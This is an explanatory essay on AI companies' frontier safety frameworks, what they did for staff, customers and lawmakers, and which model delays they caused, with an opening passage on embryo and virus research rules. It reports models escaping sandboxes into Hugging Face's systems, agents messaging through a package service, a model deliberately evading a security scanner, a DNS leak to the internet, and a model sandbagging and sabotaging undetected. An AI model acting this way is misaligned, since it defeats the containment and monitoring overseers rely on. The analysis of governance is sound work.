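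Covid-19 is probably the biggest reason the American framework collapsed when it did. Scientists had been arguing about it for years, but the pandemic gave millions of people a reason to care, and when Trump signed the order, he implied that such research might have caused the pandemic. Embryo research has never faced a comparable test. An embryo kept for 15 days can't escape and infect anyone. Many people also know a child born through IVF, while the benefits of enhancing viruses are harder to see. We don't know whether the HFEA would have kept the public's trust if people had suspected one of its licensed laboratories of causing a pandemic.

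The 2026 policy includes versions of both British ideas, an outright ban and a review body separate from any one funder. But the ban is much less clear than a limit set in days, because it applies only to research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which experts will have to judge case by case. The funding agencies also set up the review body and make the final funding decisions. They were supposed to have it in place by mid-October, but as of early December there appears to be no public announcement of it. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the body exists and the agencies have issued their guidance.

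## How AI companies' safety frameworks reassure staff, customers and lawmakers

AI companies wrote the first safety rules for their own most capable models, whereas governments decided how far research on embryos and enhanced viruses could go. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind the next spring. No law required these frontier safety frameworks, and each company could rewrite its own whenever it liked.

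A safety framework can speed up AI only if it reassures people who might otherwise slow it down. Engineers could refuse to join a company they think is reckless, customers could refuse to buy from it, and lawmakers could impose stricter rules.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A company lists the ways its models could cause a catastrophe. It sets a capability threshold for each one and tests whether new models have reached it. The company promises that if a model reaches a threshold, it will add certain safeguards and hold the model back until they are ready.

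OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It applies only to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do damage even if it is never released.

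OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model, and staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. A Safeguards Report then lists each way the harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well the prevention works and how much risk remains. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

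Nearly all of this is procedural. The exception is that, for Critical abilities, OpenAI requires itself to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Those industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

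| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| When the company promises to hold back | When safeguards don't "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | For the most capable models, when it has a clear lead, or when all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
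| If a rival is reckless | May lower its safeguards, but must say so and stay more protective than the rival | May cite rivals' risks as a reason to go ahead, but the board and an oversight trust must approve if this plays a major role |
| What staff can see | A summary of test results and recommendations, on request | Risk reports, complete for at least 200 people and lightly redacted for most others |

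Anthropic's promise used to be simpler. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy.

It is often hard to tell whether a model has passed a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) gave an example when it rewrote its policy in February. Its models had passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The same month, it decided that its model Claude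 Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that ruling this out took judgments "more subjective than we would like".

### GPT-6 Astra, from test to release

In early August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra performed so well in the company's tests that OpenAI became worried. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

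OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Since those flaws were public, Astra might have learned about them in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, and it produced an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

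Next, OpenAI set out to show that the safeguards were good enough. It considered two possible causes of disaster: a malicious user and a model that attacks something without being told to.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious requests more reliably. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into helping), compared with 59% for Sol. But if an attacker tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed in getting past Astra's refusals about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore used other safeguards as well, including programs that look for signs of misuse, and at first gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

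OpenAI tested what the model would do by itself by giving it extremely hard hacking exercises and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop it if it seems to be doing something unauthorized.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm.

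That is the framework's standard for release, and it is not quantified. The 2025 document also didn't list the safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. Instead, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a framework to codify its new practices was still in progress. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged whether its own safeguards met a standard it was still writing.

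The framework also led OpenAI to do real work, and to delay parts of Astra's development while it did. It probably slowed OpenAI down compared with having no rule, but it gave the company a way to release a model that can hack well-protected systems by itself, which a law could have banned.

### Staff and recruits

Anthropic explicitly includes employees in its policy's audience. It wants outside reviewers' judgments to carry weight "in the eyes of the public as well as our employees". Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and can send the report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people, including former employees, from raising safety concerns publicly. At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation.

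These provisions could calm a worried engineer, but they could also help that engineer slow the company down, because an objection is much harder to dismiss when the engineer can cite the company's own risk report. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed access to the complete reports, which all staff with regular clearance could previously read. It now guarantees access to only 200 people. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

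Anthropic says the policy changed what its staff worked on. It reports that requiring safeguards before a model could launch made their importance clear across a large organization, and that it built better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests in order to comply. This claim about effort is little help in judging whether anyone took or kept a job because of the policy.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly defended such frameworks in October 2023. A company would need its framework to convince people like him, but he had joined Anthropic before it published one.

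OpenAI's framework failed to reassure some of the people who knew most about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on controlling future systems, resigned that May, five months after OpenAI published its first framework. He said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and he joined Anthropic later that month.

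Leike may have had many reasons for choosing Anthropic, but his move suggests that a reputation for caution can help a company recruit from a rival, much as Cambridge drew gene-splicing laboratories away from Somerville. Such recruiting speeds up AI development only if the people who move would otherwise have left the field or are more productive in their new jobs.

### Investors and customers

Neither framework contains much that is aimed at customers. OpenAI says the public, governments and its industry peers need to be able to trust that it follows its policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with its policy, which seems more likely to restrain sales than to help them.

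Investors and customers also hadn't been waiting for a framework. ChatGPT came out almost ten months before Anthropic published the first one. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic six days after that, but the companies must have been negotiating for much longer. In terms of the funding model, these sponsors already thought the chance of acceptance was high, so a safety rule couldn't raise it much.

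Astra's buyers did notice the drawbacks of its safeguards. OpenAI warned users that its safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own vulnerabilities. OpenAI put the overhead for its internal monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. The Pentagon, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for insisting on a separate set of limits.

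Safety frameworks may help sales most through customer vetting. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities from the first testers to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass its filters. Without vetting, a company might have to withhold a dangerous ability from everyone. Checking customers lets it sell the ability to a bank's security team while refusing strangers. This brings the product to market sooner and may well make it safer.

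A framework's promise to stop can suit both nervous researchers and investors if it is conditional and leaves room for judgment. Investors might otherwise dislike the promise, because a company that really might halt for a year is a riskier investment than one that won't. With a conditional promise, a researcher may remember the promise and an investor the conditions, and this misunderstanding can last until a model reaches the threshold.

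### Lawmakers

A company's safety framework gives lawmakers rules they can copy into legislation. It can also give them a reason to delay legislating, if the industry seems to be managing the risks itself.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety work to encourage lawmakers to wait. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that firms can use technology to avoid existing laws and can lobby to change future ones. Yew and Judge think that companies can now use safety technologies to lobby as well. They include evaluations, the tests at the centre of every frontier safety framework, among these technologies. By presenting testing as a rigorous but immature science in which industry has the expertise, companies direct attention away from binding law and towards voluntary standards. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning,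 in which firefighters burn the vegetation ahead of a wildfire so that it has nothing left to burn.

Their evidence includes what companies told governments. In 2023, in response to a request for comment, OpenAI suggested that officials focus on developing "nascent" methods of evaluation. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI. He argued that the "nascency" of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

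These statements show what the companies wanted, but not that they got it. Anthropic also told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. Newsom vetoed it the next month. His main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, not that companies could be trusted to regulate themselves.

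Anthropic's inconclusive biology trial later confirmed Amodei's view that the science was immature. But if the tests are too uncertain for a legislature to base a law on, they are also a weak basis for a company's decision to release a model.

Yew and Judge describe a second function that safety measures might have even if they are effective. This makes their argument harder to refute, but also harder to confirm, because a company that sincerely wanted better tests before a law was passed would have written much the same letters.

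### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling

People who worried about AI were arguing about these policies within weeks of Anthropic publishing its first one. In March 2023, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic instead offered to keep training them under certain conditions.

Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, thought the name "responsible scaling" was misleading because it suggested that companies knew how to scale responsibly. In industries such as nuclear power, he pointed out, a developer first decides how much risk is acceptable and then has to show that the real risk is lower. American regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to have no more than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Anthropic's policy set no such limit. It listed the steps the company would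 take if a model reached a certain level, but not how likely a disaster would be after those steps. So a company could follow its policy fully and still impose a risk that the public would not have accepted.

Campos also objected to an escape clause that let a company drop its commitments if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. A company that sees itself as the responsible one can nearly always find such a rival. He also complained that the policies treated a long halt as unthinkable. He liked some parts of them, including tests for dangerous abilities and requirements to meet before going further. But he wanted companies to call the policies voluntary commitments and to say openly that governments shouldn't adopt them as law.

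His complaint about long halts fits the language of the current documents. OpenAI introduces its framework as a way to "safely unlock" the benefits of advanced AI. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but any company can use this argument at any time to justify continuing.

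The defenders took the risks of AI seriously. Paul Christiano, whose research group had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, wrote that even very good ones would leave a large risk, and that a lasting, enforced global pause would reduce it further. He doubted such a pause was politically achievable and didn't want it to be the only option under discussion. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, said the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. Since it wasn't, he valued policies that people with very different views about the danger could support.

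Hubinger called his essay "RSPs are pauses done right". A plain call for a pause, he argued, doesn't specify what would have to happen for work to resume, so it is hard to agree to and easy to abandon. A scaling policy names the ability that triggers the pause and the safeguards that end it. A company can also accept such a condition before it applies, when accepting it costs little. (This is also why such a promise is weak evidence of what the company will do later.)

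All three thought voluntary policies would help bring about regulation by giving governments tested procedures and showing that companies could operate under them.

The two sides were partly using different baselines. Christiano and Karnofsky compared scaling policies with what they thought would happen otherwise, which was that companies would carry on with fewer precautions. Campos compared them with the risk management required of other dangerous industries. A comforting substitute for serious regulation could do a lot of harm if such regulation was achievable in 2023, but little harm if it wasn't.

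Campos was right to single out the escape clause. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to keep risks acceptably low whatever other developers did, and gave competition as a main reason. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. The text had never fully supported that impression, so some of the reassurance people took from the policy rested on a misreading. Many people also misread the Pentagon's directive, taking it for a ban, but that misreading probably discouraged people from building weapons.

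### When the frameworks became law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with its AI Act, also asks such developers to write a framework.

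All three resemble the companies' voluntary frameworks, which GovAI says served as a foundation for them. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the principles behind the frameworks helped to inform early policy. OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Anthropic's policy as the parallel for its two main reports. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for meeting the Californian and European requirements. It draws on a proposal for voluntary commitments, called responsible scaling policies, that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had introduced less than three years earlier.

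The defenders predicted this. Critics who feared that voluntary policies would prevent any legislation were wrong, at least in California, New York and Europe. In February 2026, Anthropic complained that safety discussions had yet to gain traction at the federal level, and blamed a shift towards competitiveness and economic growth.

The critics have a stronger case when they point to the content of the laws. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, set a substantive but vague limit: it would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, is mostly procedural. A developer has to explain how it sets its thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them, but it chooses the thresholds itself. The EU code goes a little further, because companies that sign it agree to proceed only if the risks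 are acceptable, though they also write the criteria for what is acceptable.

Company frameworks were only part of the reason California chose the weaker law. SB 1047, the stronger bill, would also have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, so its supporters saw no conflict between company plans and firm limits. After that bill failed amid strong opposition from much of the industry, Wiener needed one that Newsom would sign. The frameworks made a procedural law, SB 53, easy to write and easy for the leading companies to accept, since those companies were already doing much of what it required. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

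SB 53 probably slows development slightly compared with having no law, while giving the public more information and making a company's published plan enforceable. It leaves companies freer to move quickly than SB 1047 would have. Nobody knows whether a stricter bill would eventually have passed if the companies had never written frameworks, but the veto of SB 1047 suggests that no such bill was close to becoming law.

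Making the frameworks compulsory has led companies to keep two sets of documents, an effect that neither side emphasized in 2023. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law, while its new governance document explained how it meets legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses regulations in a separate compliance framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This lets a company promise more than the law requires without turning every ambition into a legal risk. However, a regulator may have little power over a promise to stop if the company makes it only in the voluntary document, which it can still rewrite.

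## Whether AI companies' safety frameworks have delayed any model

A frontier safety framework slows AI development only if the company sometimes holds a model back because of it. The clearest known case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 because it might have reached a written threshold. Most other known delays followed an accident or came from a decision that no written rule required.

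| Date | Model or work affected | Trigger | Length of delay | Rule or incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | None, though testers reportedly had only about a week | None | Neither |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Tests couldn't rule out dangerous help with weapons | None reported | Written threshold |
| 2025 | New models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Similar doubts about biological weapons | None reported | Written threshold |
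| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Strong hacking ability | Selected partners only at launch | Neither |
| Mid-2026 | An OpenAI model for long tasks | It worked around a security scanner | Internal use stopped while OpenAI rebuilt the safeguards | Incident |
| July 2026 | OpenAI research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Models broke into Hugging Face | Varied by job | Incident |
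| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Tests couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability | At most 27 days | Written threshold |
| Announced 18 August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI | The break-in and Astra's test results | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Both |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Incident |
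| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic's next big training run | Time to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks | Neither |

Companies also held models back before they had frameworks. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety testing and adjustment. It published its first framework nine months after the release. Some of the six months went to ordinary product work, but the wait was longer than any delay in the table. A company that delays a model today might have done so even without a written policy.

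### Stronger safeguards, no known delay

Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. These safeguards add filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and security to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed them.

The safeguards don't seem to have delayed Opus 4. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without these safeguards. If the extra work had delayed only Opus 4, Sonnet 4 would probably have come out first, although Anthropic may have held Sonnet 4 back to launch the two together.

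About a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. This made it easier to meet on time. A company that can edit a requirement shortly before it applies may avoid a delay without breaking any promise.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind did much the same as Anthropic that year. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that all three companies had strengthened their safeguards because tests before release couldn't rule out that new models would help someone make biological weapons. The thresholds clearly affected what the companies did, but there is no sign that they changed release dates.

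GPT-4o is the best documented case of a framework failing to slow a launch. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety testing into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. It rated the model as medium risk, and its framework allowed it to release models with that rating. Under the framework, then, OpenAI's only reason to wait was to do the tests more carefully.

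Claude Mythos Preview was the most prominent model that a company kept from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, for defensive security work, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required this restriction. The policy listed biological and chemical weapons among its main dangers, but not hacking.

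### The break-in at Hugging Face and the delay to Astra

In July 2026, during an internal hacking test, OpenAI's models broke out of the company's isolated research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for storing software packages. They reached the internet through the same service. The model mainly responsible was a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never planned to release.

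The framework wasn't well suited to preventing this, because OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. It had rated Sol High for hacking, one level below Critical. If the research model was also High, it could break into another company's systems without reaching the level that required those safeguards.

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked the other jobs one at a time.

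On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its framework's Critical threshold, and it paused any work on the model that didn't yet meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold.

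This is the strongest evidence that a framework has delayed a model, because OpenAI cited the rule when it announced the delay. But OpenAI had a reason to credit its framework, and after the July break-in it might have delayed a model that was very good at hacking anyway.

The delay to Astra's release was probably short. OpenAI announced its decision on 7 August and released the model on 3 September. It can't have been planning to release Astra before the announcement, so the decision delayed the release by at most 27 days. If OpenAI had been aiming for late August, the delay would have been about a week.

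On 18 August, OpenAI announced a separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's results as reasons, so nobody can say how much of the pause was due to the framework. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while OpenAI looked for evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

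A less well-known pause was also a response to a model's behavior rather than to a test score. A model built for long tasks got around a security scanner. According to OpenAI, the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this on purpose. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a system that approved actions one at a time could miss the plan. OpenAI stopped using the model internally and built monitoring that follows the whole sequence of actions.

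### The September pause and what changed afterwards

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was working on a training task in an environment meant to restrict its internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

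OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. The model that had reached the internet was delayed by more than 11 days because OpenAI abandoned its training run and started a new one. The delays happened because a model exploited a configuration error, and no capability threshold was involved.

Before announcing in October that the work had resumed, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own defences. They found weaknesses besides the one behind the September leak. The headings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) list ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

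OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a new system that divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before the model enters each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm on its own. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, behind three separate barriers. Once staff start using a model in their work, the model can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages, so OpenAI has to depend more on the model's good behaviour. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is prepared to stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety falls short.

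OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also cuts off the output if Control Room itself fails, which is a direct response to the failed shutdown in September.

These changes move the burden of proof. Under the 2025 framework, the strictest rules applied to a model's development only if the model looked dangerous enough to cross a threshold. Under the new system, a model needs evidence of safety to go on to the next stage. OpenAI had already argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the detailed arguments that the aviation and nuclear power industries use, as a goal.

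The new system could cause more delays than the old one, since a missing document would be enough to stop a run, but the delays could be shorter. In September OpenAI stopped a whole class of work because of one leak. If it can reliably halt a single job in 35 seconds, it may let the others continue. OpenAI still decides whether its own evidence is good enough, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews only some of these decisions.

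### Promises that the companies loosened

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made it easier to go ahead when a rival does.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it can't comply with its safety procedures | 2026: "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its recommendations for the whole industry |

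OpenAI reasoned that a reckless release by someone else would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. It promised to confirm first that the situation had changed. The old wording was also less strict than it looks, because "post-mitigation" means after adding safeguards. OpenAI could therefore release a dangerous model if safeguards brought its score down to medium.

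OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause that lets it lower its requirements. The clause may still have had an effect, because a manager who knows about it has less reason to prepare for the stricter requirements.

Anthropic's change went further. Besides citing competition, Anthropic argued that some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. If so, a promise to wait for them could have meant stopping development indefinitely while other companies continued.

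Nine months later Anthropic did delay a model on its own. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had postponed the company's next pretraining run from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make it work. He said no particular security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

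The longest delay in the table came after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Perhaps the promise never mattered much and the company's leaders slow down when they are worried, or perhaps the remaining policy, with its risk reports and required safeguards, still influenced them. Either way, the strictness of a promise has been a poor guide to when a company will wait.

### Why a short list of delays is hard to interpret

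A framework might cause few delays because its rules are weak, but a good framework could also cause few delays by making the company prepare early. Suppose a model takes ten months to train and its safeguards take four months to build. A company that starts on the safeguards six months into training loses no time, while one that waits until training ends releases the model four months late. A list of delays would include only the second company, though both did the same safety work.

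OpenAI has done some of this early work. In June 2025 it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. That December, Coulton (2025) reported in a short Bloomberg item, *OpenAI*, that the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk.

To show that preparation explains the lack of delays, a company could publish the dates when it started and finished each safeguard, along with the results of outsiders' attempts to break it. The test results matter because a safeguard can be ready on time and still not work. Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' defences about half the time.

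Evidence of weak rules might be an internal memo in which testers asked for more time and executives refused, or a requirement that the company relaxed shortly before a model would have failed it. Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025 fits the second example, though the change alone doesn't show that Opus 4 would otherwise have been late.

The thresholds could also be too high, in which case we would expect models rated below them to keep causing serious incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face is one warning sign. If models rated well below Critical caused many such incidents, OpenAI would have to lower that threshold or, as it has begun to do, apply strict controls regardless of the rating.

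All of this assumes that the tests work. Open Philanthropy warned that "if-then" commitments, which require a safeguard if a model has a certain ability, depend on accurate tests, and that the science of testing wasn't on track to provide them. A test that misses a dangerous ability causes no delay. Astra can fail a test on purpose without being detected, which makes it harder to rule out a missed ability as the reason a model wasn't delayed.

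The record so far partly supports each explanation. Thresholds have led companies to build safeguards earlier than they otherwise might have, and in Astra's case to stop work. But most of OpenAI's stoppages in 2026 began because something had gone wrong.

### What outside assessors can see

Until recently, outsiders had to rely mostly on what companies chose to publish, which rarely includes the memos and dates that would show which of these explanations is right. After the July break-in, OpenAI let METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, publish their own reports on it.

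Anthropic has offered more regular access. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out the company's plan to give outside evaluators about the same access to processes, systems and data as its internal risk teams. The evaluators would check its safety practices, report incidents and track how much of its AI research was done by AI, how well people oversaw its AI agents, and how it divided its computing power. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

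OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An embedded assessor could see whether a safeguard was ready before the test that required it, or whether a team asked for a delay that the public never heard about. That would be much better evidence than public announcements. The assessor would still miss projects that researchers dropped before proposing them, and one whose agreed scope covers only monitoring may never see how executives chose a launch date. None of these assessors can stop a release. Their presence might also reassure customers and lawmakers before the assessors have found anything, so what they publish in the next year or two will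 matter more than their access.

### A ceiling, or a target to build up to

In November 2026 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on the models themselves. Their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, described human control as "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

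OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring the steps by perplexity, an indicator of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For each word (strictly, each fragment of a word), the model gives a probability *p* to what came next. The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss, and *e* raised to the power of the loss is its perplexity. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a company would promise not to go below a certain number until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

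Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although they would help competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed perplexity as one useful measure and quoted a METR researcher who thought it was better than computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and wouldn't count towards it. The last problem is serious, because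 OpenAI had felt it necessary to pause reinforcement learning in August.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives an early estimate of how much models might still improve under a limit. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a year's normal progress would take nearly two years under a fixed limit. Ivanov calls this slowdown the most that a limit could achieve and isn't sure that the result carries over, especially if companies moved all their effort into the later stages of training.

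A limit could hold some companies back and encourage others to go further, depending on what each would have done without it. Suppose companies agree to stop at 10 on some scale of ability. The limit would hold back a company that would otherwise have reached 14 by the end of the year. But a company that would have stopped at 8 because its researchers were frightened might take the limit as permission to go on to 10, since everyone has agreed that 10 is acceptable.

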